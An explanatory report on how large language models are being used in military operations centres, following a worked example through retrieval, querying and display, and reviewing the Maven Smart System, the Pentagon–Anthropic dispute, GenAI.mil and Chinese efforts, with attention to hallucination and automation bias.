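# Large language models in military operation centres: alerting, planning, monitoring and the risk of over-reliance

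## What operations centres do and how a language model is connected to their data

An operations centre is the room or network where a military headquarters watches events, tracks its forces, plans operations and issues orders. Armed forces call this work command and control. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, describes it as the function through which military authorities allocate, direct and coordinate forces. Since about 2023, several armed forces have begun to try out large language models (LLMs) for parts of this work. An LLM is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. Commanders hope that connecting an LLM to the centre's data will help staff notice events sooner, find answers without searching many systems and draft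 plans faster. The danger is that people under time pressure will follow a fluent but wrong answer or dismiss a correct one.

### A shift in the operations centre

Much of the information that reaches an operations centre during a shift is plain text. At the 618th Air Operations Center in Illinois, the largest such centre in the US military, pilots and controllers coordinate aircraft through messages and chat. Davis and Brun, in *Leveraging AI to enhance Air Operations Centers*, report that the messages are so numerous and unstructured that staff sometimes struggle to get information to the person who needs it. Operations centres also receive sensor tracks, which give the successive positions of a ship, aircraft or vehicle detected by radar and other sensors. Subordinate units send situation reports, and intelligence staff send assessments of the enemy. On US warships and in naval operations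 centres, enlisted operations specialists operate the surveillance radars, interpret the radar data and maintain the displays, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026).

Logistics data tend to be the weakest data stream. US Army artillery units report their fuel, ammunition and maintenance in a standard message that also projects their needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), these messages have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

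This work falls to the watch officer, the person on shift who monitors incoming information and decides what to pass on or act on. In an army battalion, the title is battle captain. In The Company Leader's *The Battalion Battle Captain* (2023), an officer who held the post recalls spending whole shifts at the communication systems, working out which messages merited action, then updating the common operating picture or briefing the leaders concerned. The common operating picture is the shared display of where friendly, hostile and other actors are and what they are doing. Doctrine summarises the job as receiving, analysing and distributing information. Analysis is the part that takes judgement, because the officer has to decide which messages can safely wait.

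The planning staff works on a longer timescale. In an air operations centre, its main product is the air tasking order, which sets out every flight for a 24-hour period. US doctrine allows 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of that period. Planners fix the target list 36 hours, finish the plan of attack about 24 hours and issue the order 12 hours before the period starts. One cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets, and each needs aircraft, weapons, crews, radio frequencies and refuelling. The commander sets the priorities at the beginning of the cycle and makes the decisions that the staff cannot, usually based on a briefing.

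That briefing may already be out of date. The US Army programme that trains headquarters staffs, quoted in Small Wars Journal, observed that working groups in divisions often met at times that left their products out of date, so decision boards then met with inaccurate information. US Navy officials quoted in GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026) want to move maritime operations centres from vulnerable buildings on land to decentralised digital networks. This adds to the difficulty, because people on the same watch may then work in different places and share only what is on their screens.

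### What a language model does

Training teaches an LLM to predict the next word from the words before it (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024, *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*). Given a text $w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}$, the model computes a probability $P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$ for every possible next word. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Further training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

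Nothing in that procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The model's parameters hold patterns from training text collected months or years ago, which contains nothing about the state of a runway tonight. Developers therefore add retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents or data and adds the results to the model's input, so that the model answers from them without itself being changed. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a technical survey, describes this as grounding the model by fetching relevant material and conditioning its output on that material.

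An LLM can also call other software. It writes a request, such as a database query, in an agreed format. Ordinary code runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a system that repeats this loop, using the last result to choose each next step. It might look up the aircraft, then their weapons, then the crews, and finally draft a message. Errors accumulate over these steps. If each of six steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right only about 74% of the time ($0.95^6 \approx 0.74$). This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are rarely independent and a good agent may catch an earlier mistake.

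### One question, followed through the system

In an invented example, missiles hit an air base at 02:10. Four aircraft are due to leave the base at 06:00, each carrying a particular cruise missile. At 02:40 the watch officer types, "Which aircraft at the base can still fly the 06:00 mission?" A maintenance database, last updated at 22:00, lists fourteen aircraft there. A chat message sent by the base engineers at 02:25 gives the length of runway still usable. The squadron keeps the pilots' qualifications in a spreadsheet.

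Before anyone asks a question, software has to ingest these sources and put them into a common structure. Each aircraft becomes a record with a tail number, location, state of repair and time of last update, linked to a squadron, weapons and crews. Stale data are an obvious hazard, since every maintenance entry in the example predates the attack. A missing link between databases is harder to spot. The following case is close to one given by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. A target requires four missiles of one type, and a squadron has two F-35 fighters that can carry two each and two pilots free to fly them. But pilots need a specific qualification to use the missile, and if the qualification records have not been connected, the system cannot establish whether these two hold it. Someone has to contact the squadron to find out.

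Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard access to data as the main obstacle to such systems, ahead of software development. The data exist, but units keep them in local spreadsheets and slides and regard them as administrative. Their owners hesitate to share them, partly because they reasonably fear that outsiders will misread them. Copies also become inconsistent. If planners move a site from the target list to the no-strike list and another office still works from last week's file, civilians can die. This danger already exists without LLMs, and a shared, current store of data would reduce it.

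Next the system has to check which records this user may see. Unlike the data in most office software, military data can include unclassified facts that become classified when combined. Caballero and Jenkins report that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in August 2023 to find low-risk uses for generative AI, examined how LLMs affect this rule. A filter that checks records one at a time can pass every item, and the model can then combine them into a paragraph that the user is not cleared to read. A filter can also leave the officer with a partial list that looks complete, for example if it removes six of the fourteen aircraft because they belong to a more secret programme and the screen does not show that any are missing.

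The next step is retrieval. For documents and chat, a common method converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The search converts the question into a vector too and returns the $k$ closest passages. This works well when the answer lies in one or two places, but badly for "which aircraft", because a correct answer needs every aircraft. If each of the fourteen has its own damage report and $k$ is ten, at least four reports never reach the model. The search may also miss the engineers' message if that message uses a runway number and an abbreviation where the question has "base" and "fly". *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes one remedy, in which software builds a network of linked facts from the documents and summarises its parts in advance, so that the model can answer questions about the whole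 collection. In an operations centre, those summaries would be out of date within minutes of an attack.

For structured data, a query is the better tool because a database returns every row that matches. The LLM translates the officer's sentence into the query. Caballero and Jenkins describe an early prototype, built by cadets at the US Air Force Academy, that let a user ask in plain words for pilot-training graduation rates by commissioning source and get a chart with an explanation. The typical failure is a query that runs without error but doesn't match what the officer asked. For example, a query that filters by an aircraft's home base instead of its present location would leave out visiting aircraft at the damaged base and include some that are safely elsewhere.

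The system now combines its instructions, the question and the retrieved items into one text and calls the model. If the items show nine undamaged aircraft but contain nothing about pilots, a sound reply would list the nine aircraft and say that information about pilots is missing. The model may instead add that qualified crews are available, because such a sentence commonly follows such a list. This is a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by its sources. In the summary of an earlier report on decision support, CSET warns that LLMs can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Fabricated justifications are especially troublesome in an operations centre because a busy officer may take them as a sign that somebody has checked the answer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that tools to detect such failures automatically,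 or to warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong, mostly do not exist yet. Even plain summaries can contain hallucinations, and Caballero and Jenkins consider that a hallucinated summary could have catastrophic effects in wartime if senior leaders act on it.

The way an answer is displayed affects how easily the officer can check it. "Nine aircraft can fly the mission" gives him nothing to check. A list of nine tail numbers, each with a link to its maintenance record and the time 22:00 beside it, shows him that all the evidence is older than the attack. The record of where information came from and what was done to it is called its provenance, and a system can lose it at several points. Ingestion may drop the time stamp. A summary may merge two chat messages that both repeat a single engineer's report, so that one observation looks like independent confirmation. Even when a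 link leads the officer to the source document, he still has to read it to find out whether the sentence on the screen follows from it.

Finally, the watch officer decides whether to pass the list straight to the planners or first spend ten minutes telephoning the squadron. In some systems, the step after approval is automatic. Once a human approves a target in the Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known decision-support system, the software sends the fire orders to the artillery units. In such systems, the approval is the last chance to catch an error from the earlier steps.

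### What other software does

Reports on military AI often use "AI" as a single label for programs that work quite differently and fail in different ways. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed products on offer and found that vendors combined computer vision, data fusion, anomaly detection, recommendation systems and, most recently, LLMs.

In the example, a computer vision model could find the craters in a satellite photograph. It learns from labelled images, and its accuracy depends on how closely the new image resembles them. Probasco and colleagues point out that a model trained to detect flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may not work well on Russian or German landscapes. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors into one track. An ordinary database can count the aircraft, and the count will be correct if the entries are.

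An optimiser is the right tool for assigning aircraft to missions. A programmer writes the problem as a set of yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of aircraft and mission, and adds constraints. For example, no aircraft can fly two missions at once, every weapon must fit its carrier, and every aircraft must have enough fuel. The optimiser searches for an assignment that satisfies all the constraints and scores well on some measure, such as the priority of the targets struck. An LLM that writes a plan as text does not guarantee that the plan meets the constraints, although it can translate a planner's wishes into constraints or explain the result. Neither tool corrects bad input. If an optimiser runs on the 22:00 records, it will schedule aircraft that have since been destroyed.

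Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use this distinction when they sketch an AI system for the air tasking cycle. They compare allocating aircraft with delivering parcels, which companies such as FedEx and UPS already schedule with algorithms. They estimate that a step that now takes 12 to 18 hours might take a few hours, including human review. This is a projection, since no such system exists yet, and aircraft face enemy fire while delivery vans do not. They see a narrow role for LLMs. The air tasking order has a rigid format that existing software can fill in. A language model might help with the accompanying special instructions, which aircrews read as prose, and with the versions of documents edited for release to partner nations. They explicitly reject a single agentic LLM that "does it all".

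### Three uses and six functions

An operations centre can use an LLM for alerting, planning and question answering. In alerting, the system monitors incoming data streams and flags items without being asked, such as a chat message about contaminated fuel or a ship that has changed its pattern of movement. In planning, it drafts or compares courses of action, which are possible plans specified in enough detail to be compared with one another. In question answering, it responds to a person's query, as in the example of the damaged base. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list real "last-minute questions" of this sort from their own experience, such as which cruise missiles a ship can still fire after half its launch cells have failed.

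Whether a model answers questions or raises alerts affects how people discover its errors. A person who asks a question expects an answer and can judge it, but when the model fails to raise an alert, nothing on the screen shows that one is missing.

Probasco and colleagues sort the proposals somewhat differently, into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Their prediction group includes forecasts of political instability and of a plan's chance of success. They advise extra scrutiny of these forecasts because human decisions do not follow well-understood physical laws, and some uncertainty remains however much data is available. They also object to products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy". When one chat window accepts every kind of request, users cannot tell which tasks anyone has tested, and the conversational style encourages them to try more tasks.

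An LLM is usually one component of a larger decision-support system, which is software that gathers and analyses information or proposes options while a person decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-enabled decision-support system as one that performs six functions.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in and connects many kinds of data, in near real time | Position reports, weather, orders and chat feed one store of data |
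| Generate | Produces information suited to a user's role | A logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition, with options for resupply |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer rearranges the screen for the task in hand |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | The software drafts a situation update or a formatted order |
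| Share | Passes suitable parts of the data to other authorised users | A partner receives a version with restricted details removed |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Target data reach the artillery's own control system without retyping |

Language models contribute mainly where the output is text: answers and summaries under "generate", drafts under "automate", and edited versions under "share". Ingesting data and interfacing with older systems are mostly conventional engineering. Most of the stale records and missing links arise in that work, so a better language model would not fix them.

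### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. At the damaged base, an example would be a watch officer who stops telephoning the squadrons after each attack because a list now appears on the screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which officers, who learn over a career to double-check what they receive, may do so less if they believe that the system "already cross-checks everything".

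The bias can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, the officer reports nine aircraft ready for 06:00 when the runway is too short for any of them to take off with a full load. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the alerting tool does not flag the message about contaminated fuel, and refuelling continues because the officer no longer reads that chat channel himself.

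Over-reliance means following a tool's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or other evidence could have shown this. The officer who reported nine aircraft over-relied on the tool if the engineers' message about the runway was open on the next screen. If no such message had arrived and nobody could have known, he made the same mistake without over-relying, and the data needs fixing rather than his training.

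Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject or discount a machine's advice even when it is right or better than their own judgement. Suppose the system gave a false alarm last week. Tonight it correctly lists four serviceable aircraft, properly armed and crewed, at a smaller airfield nearby, but the planner distrusts the list and cancels the mission without checking it.

How often staff accept the system's answers does not show whether their trust is sound or misplaced. An officer who accepts every answer never shows algorithm aversion but makes a commission error whenever the system gives bad advice, while one who rejects every answer avoids commission errors but also dismisses good advice. To judge an officer's trust, an investigator has to know which answers were right and what else the officer could have seen at the time.

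## Systems in use: what official documents and reporting show

The Maven Smart System is the main US example of an operations-centre platform with a language model inside it. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper by two researchers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper draws on video demonstrations, press reports, a book by Katrina Manson and unpublished documents from Palantir, the data company that builds the software. It describes the design in some detail but cites no test of the language tools' accuracy.

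### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards. "Maven" still refers to a wider programme that includes computer vision models for drone and satellite imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform where staff view the output of those models alongside other information.

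In 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Industry contacts told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. On the map, a yellow box marks each object that a computer vision model flags as a possible target, and an analyst has to confirm the label. On the same screen, the user can then compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, before ordering the strike and watching the result. CSIS maintains that this speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to show that rigour and judgement are maintained.

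Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it. His figures are a rough estimate, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from connecting the data, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also regard as the harder part of the job.

Every US combatant command now uses Maven. These joint headquarters each run operations in a region or in a field such as special operations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. His office is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgets, partly because the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, exposed the lack of a good 90-day picture of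 munitions stocks. The total number of users is uncertain. Press reports put it above 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Marine Corps' own published count is about 5,500 Marines using the system in one month in the summer of 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Since 1 October, a new licence has opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves.

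On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. In his memo, quoted in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), he argued that this would provide stable funding. He gave Stanley's office 30 days to take over the system, and DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page gives the deadline for the whole change as 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a related fire-control network. Feinberg's decision shows commitment to Maven but is weak evidence that the system performs well. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the wider command-and-control effort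 that Maven serves, and had not yet set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them.

### The language tools inside Maven

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to LLMs. CSIS found three general tools in the company's documents. With Maven Threads, users upload documents and ask for analyses of them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and software. Maven Logic lets staff build, test and release functions that run on an LLM without writing code.

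An engineer officer at the damaged air base in the earlier example could use Maven Logic to build a function that reads each incoming message and extracts the usable length of runway. The function might work on the five messages he tests and then misread a sixth that gives the length in feet. By then, other units could be relying on the number without knowing that an LLM had produced it. CSIS does not say who must approve such a function before colleagues use it.

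A more specialised tool, Machine-Assisted Disclosure, helps staff decide what they may share with foreign partners and includes a policy library that runs on an LLM. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, described a similar use to a congressional committee in May 2026. According to the AP news agency, he said his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into a version at the lower secret level within seconds, so that drone operators could have it. A disclosure tool can let through a detail that should have stayed top secret or remove a caveat that the drone operator needs, and its speed does not show whether it has made either error.

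A 2023 Palantir demonstration video used an invented scenario and showed capabilities that were still planned. In it, an analyst asks an assistant about enemy forces, receives proposed courses of action and starts one from the same window. In a March 2026 blog post, the company described how detections from another firm's vision software entered Maven, where agents could answer questions about them. If the vision software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, the LLM receives the label "missile launcher" in a record, with no image to check it against.

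Anonymous sources familiar with the system told the BBC in October 2026 that analysts fed data from Maven into Anthropic's Claude and other LLMs for tasks such as identifying potential targets. A source who had seen a Palantir demonstration said that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Futurism's *Killer Claude* cites anonymous Washington Post sources who said that Maven, with Claude inside it, produced precise coordinates for strikes in Iran and ranked the targets by importance. None of these accounts separates the LLM's role from that of the computer vision, the database and the ranking algorithm, and the coordinates in particular could have come straight from a sensor.

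Terrill reports that officials also say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take 12,500 people. "Process" may mean only that software makes the pages searchable. But if staff rely on an LLM to pick out what matters, nobody can check by hand what it passed over, and staff would discover omission errors only through their consequences.

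### What the headline figures measure

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS, which calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Officials quoted by Terrill put the number at more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. If both figures are right, the pace fell by about two thirds after the first day, so the opening rate probably depended a good deal on target lists that planners had prepared before the war.

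Both figures are measures of output, so an empty building counts as much as a working headquarters. To judge whether the targeting was correct, readers would need to know how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected, how many strikes hit something other than what the staff believed was there, and how many mistakes a reviewer could have caught in the time available. Officials have published the totals without these numbers.

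The best-known claim about efficiency is that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000. It comes from a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, in its Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. According to the passage CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The AP attributes the study to CSET and reports the same efficiency "with 2,000 fewer service members", but doesn't mention that the corps achieved it in exercises.

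That omission matters because a wartime cell has to work around the clock for weeks, with real losses, broken communications and an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Twenty years of other improvements in networks, sensors and weapons also separate the two cells. The two head counts may not cover the same work, because a small cell can depend on data engineers, contractors and imagery analysts elsewhere. The result is still impressive evidence that software can remove a great deal of copying and relaying. But it is little evidence about LLMs, because Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024, when most or all of those exercises were over.

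The one figure in circulation for the LLMs themselves comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's computer vision models. The official told Manson that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure from her book, but the passage as CSIS gives it does not specify a task, a baseline or a measure of error.

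If the two gains multiply, targeting would be 50 times faster, and an hour's work would take 72 seconds. Cukor's remark allows a rough check. If analysis took 3% of the time and software removed the other 97%, the work would go about 33 times faster ($1/0.03 \approx 33$). To reach 50, staff would also have to spend a third less time on the analysis. The two men may have had different tasks in mind, so this does not refute the 50-fold figure, but it does show that beyond a certain point, working faster requires people to spend less time thinking about the target.

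### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

For most of the time Maven has used LLMs, it used Claude. In July 2025, the Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic under a contract worth up to $200 million and signed similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Claude was still the only model available on the military's classified systems.

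By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the terms for using Claude. Under its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon set out to test leading models in combat, intelligence and administration, and required AI companies to renegotiate their contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its existing restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

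Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar both uses. He also said, in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), that people have to trust the armed forces to some extent to behave properly. Officials told Axios that the military could not be expected to argue with a supplier over individual uses. They pointed to the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, in which US forces had used Claude. The Pentagon claims that an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denies.

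Anthropic's spokesperson said the two limits did not affect any current operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that AI could give the government vast new powers of surveillance. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he shared Anthropic's red lines, although his company, like Google and xAI, had agreed to lawful use in general.

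If the law already forbids everything Anthropic fears, the restrictions should be little burden to the Pentagon. They limit it further only if the law allows something Anthropic objects to. The Pentagon's best reply is that a restriction is a burden even when nobody intends to break it, because somebody has to decide whether it applies in each unclear case, and a commander does not want to wait for a company's answer during an operation. Neither restriction addresses the ordinary risk in an operations centre, which is that an officer approves a tool's proposed target without looking at it. Such a tool is not a fully autonomous weapon, and Anthropic's terms as reported would have allowed this use.

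On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. He first said that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with the company, but the government later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports. Anthropic sued. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company on the broader federal restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation by two votes to one. Both rulings stand, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, so the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

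### Replacing a model inside a classified system

In March, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Michael predicted little disruption. Stanley was more cautious, saying it would take over a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The deadline then slipped. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but a 6 March memo from the department's chief information officer allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a second memo, stamped 2 April, again allowed 180 days. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

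Part of the delay comes from the network. Developers cannot simply connect a classified system to a model in a public cloud, and Michael said that he could not just turn on other models because these are protected systems that take a lot of work to integrate. Another part comes from what Palantir had built around the model. Two people familiar with the matter told Jeans and Stone of Reuters that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and one of the two said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A prompt is the standing instruction that accompanies each request. A prompt that reliably makes Claude write "no data on pilots" when the records are missing may not have that effect on another model. The new model may also format database requests incorrectly, so that they fail or return the wrong rows. Engineers therefore have to test each workflow again.

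Replacing a model also means retraining its users. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining people who had learned to rely on the model would take much longer than removing it. An analyst who has worked with one model for a year has some sense of where it makes mistakes, but that knowledge may not apply to its replacement. The new model can be better on average and still make mistakes where the analyst has stopped checking for them.

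*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", as had about 90% of all the department's classified work. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT a lot better and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he did not say whether either makes fewer mistakes than Claude did. The BBC's sources, however, said that the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. The accounts are compatible if that use fell within the remaining 10%, but not if it went through Maven. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that the Marine Corps had already told Janes, a defence publisher, on 20 March that it would not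 use Claude in Maven, so different parts of the force may well have switched at different times. The claim that Maven now runs OpenAI's and xAI's models rests on Michael's word.

The Pentagon has also cleared more suppliers than it is known to use. In May 2026, it announced agreements for classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and the start-up Reflection AI. Reflection had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

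NATO has its own version of Maven, which uses different models, including some from the French company Mistral AI and from Meta. It reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has full security accreditation for classified networks, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Colonel Arnel David, the US officer who directs the project, says that the alliance owns the system and keeps the data on its own servers, and that developers built and deployed more than 50 applications in 2025. NATO tested the system in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence, where it automated event scripting and the opposing side's responses. This is useful to exercise staff but quite different from answering a watch officer's question about real aircraft. "Full operational capability" means that the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command.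 Without seeing those requirements, an outsider cannot tell whether they included a limit on wrong answers.

### GenAI.mil and Agent Network

Far more people in the US military use LLMs through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Hegseth told all staff in a memo to log in and make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day" (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026.

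By May, more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, entering tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents in five months, according to Pentagon figures in TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*. Even 90 million prompts would average about 70 per person, or three a week. These figures measure use, and an order to use a tool will raise use whether or not the tool helps.

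Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent described very different experiences. One has told his team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him, partly to force them to learn. The other said that he can do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid subscription to Claude, what takes four hours on government systems. He complained that he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his inbox, yet the official count includes hundreds of thousands of agents. The discrepancy may arise because the Pentagon is counting simple saved assistants, while he meant software that acts across several systems. The first official's rule can lead people to mistake running a product through an LLM for checking it.

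Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 under the AI Acceleration Strategy, comes much closer to the watch officer's job. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, the system continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. If that description is accurate, one system combines alerting with planning and leaves only the last step to a person. The commentary gives no figures on how often Agent Network raises a false alarm, misses an event or proposes something unworkable, and it does not name a headquarters that uses it.

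### Situation reports and chat

Two smaller projects deal directly with the incoming text. Since 7 July 2026, all Marine Corps units have had to file their operational situation reports through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an app inside Maven. Units at each level used to write a narrative report, which the next headquarters merged with others and passed on. According to the U.S. Marine Corps (2026) announcement, ODIN replaces the narrative with structured fields for personnel, equipment and supplies, fills in many of them from existing databases and combines them on a dashboard. The announcement says "Artificial Intelligence" is used to combine the fields but does not mention an LLM, and adding up structured fields does not need one.

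The design avoids some of the problems of language models because a number in a field leaves nothing to paraphrase. But it also loses details that would help a commander, such as a sergeant's comment that nine vehicles are ready, "but I would not trust two of them on a long march". If the maintenance database is out of date, ODIN will copy the old number faster than a clerk did. The Marine Corps promises a "single source of truth", a phrase that could discourage people from telephoning the unit to ask. It has published no comparison of the new reports with the old ones.

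The 618th Air Operations Center, by contrast, aims to keep its chat and make it easier to search. Davis and Brun describe a research project with the Air Force's AI Accelerator that would present chat messages as a searchable newsfeed, so that controllers and aircrew can find decisions in them. A related modernisation programme connects existing structured data and sends it to the people who need it. Researchers and operators work on the prototypes together, and operators' use of them supplies data to improve later answers. This is a sensible way to find out what controllers need, but Davis and Brun give no results. A simple, fair test would be to hide known messages in a day's chat and compare how many of them a controller finds with and without the tool.

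### China

Evidence on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), consists largely of patents, procurement records, research articles and contractors' advertising. *Artificial Eyes*, a report on this material by the commercial intelligence company Recorded Future, rates it "very likely" that the PLA and Chinese defence companies have adapted foreign and domestic LLMs for intelligence work, but only "likely" that the PLA has bought generative AI for that purpose. The evidence that the PLA uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to analyse open sources includes a contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool. Recorded Future warns that sellers have a reason to exaggerate and does not assess whether the technical claims are true.

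A state-owned defence institute proposed in a December 2024 patent application to train a military LLM on five kinds of intelligence, from agents' reports to satellite imagery, so that it could support every phase of intelligence work. This ambition resembles American ones. The application describes a method and is not evidence that the institute has built or used such a model.

Chinese military researchers have also written openly about the weaknesses of LLMs. In June 2024, a group from the Academy of Military Science and other institutions described a model they had built from Meta's Llama for open-source military intelligence. In the same article, they argued that current LLMs hallucinate too seriously for direct use in such work. Other researchers at the academy warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems in command and control could have catastrophic consequences.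 Recorded Future warns that models trained to conform with Communist Party ideology could make intelligence less objective. An officer would find that hard to notice, because the model's bias would match what his superiors already believe.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

Stanley argues that the old way of working is the riskiest choice. He told the conference that Defense One covered that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. His argument is strong wherever delay does harm, such as when a missile launcher will move within the hour or an air base has to warn its crews. Another Pentagon official told the AP anonymously that the aim is to help troops identify targets more quickly and so speed up strikes. But a faster strike is an improvement only if the target is right. The public figures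 cover only the speed of decisions, although Stanley's phrase "better decisions faster" also claims that their quality improves.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He said he could imagine AI one day determining what to hit, but people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. His command's senior enlisted leader and its head of acquisition both spoke of AI mainly as a way to relieve troops of administrative and mundane tasks. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, told the AP that both descriptions of military AI are true, and that the public tends to underestimate how cautious the US military is with new technology. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly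 fire and misidentified targets.

That incentive works best when commanders can see the errors. The commentary in War on the Rocks, which favours smaller headquarters with more AI, gives two reasons they may not. Officers may trust polished output that they did not produce and cannot easily check, and a staff that no longer plans by hand may be unable to do so when the network fails or the data go bad. An enemy could exploit the first weakness without touching the software, by placing decoys where the sensors will find them. The commentary therefore recommends cutting the posts that produce information and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it. However, many of those officers learned their trade in the posts that would be cut, so a headquarters that followed this advice would need another way to develop their successors.

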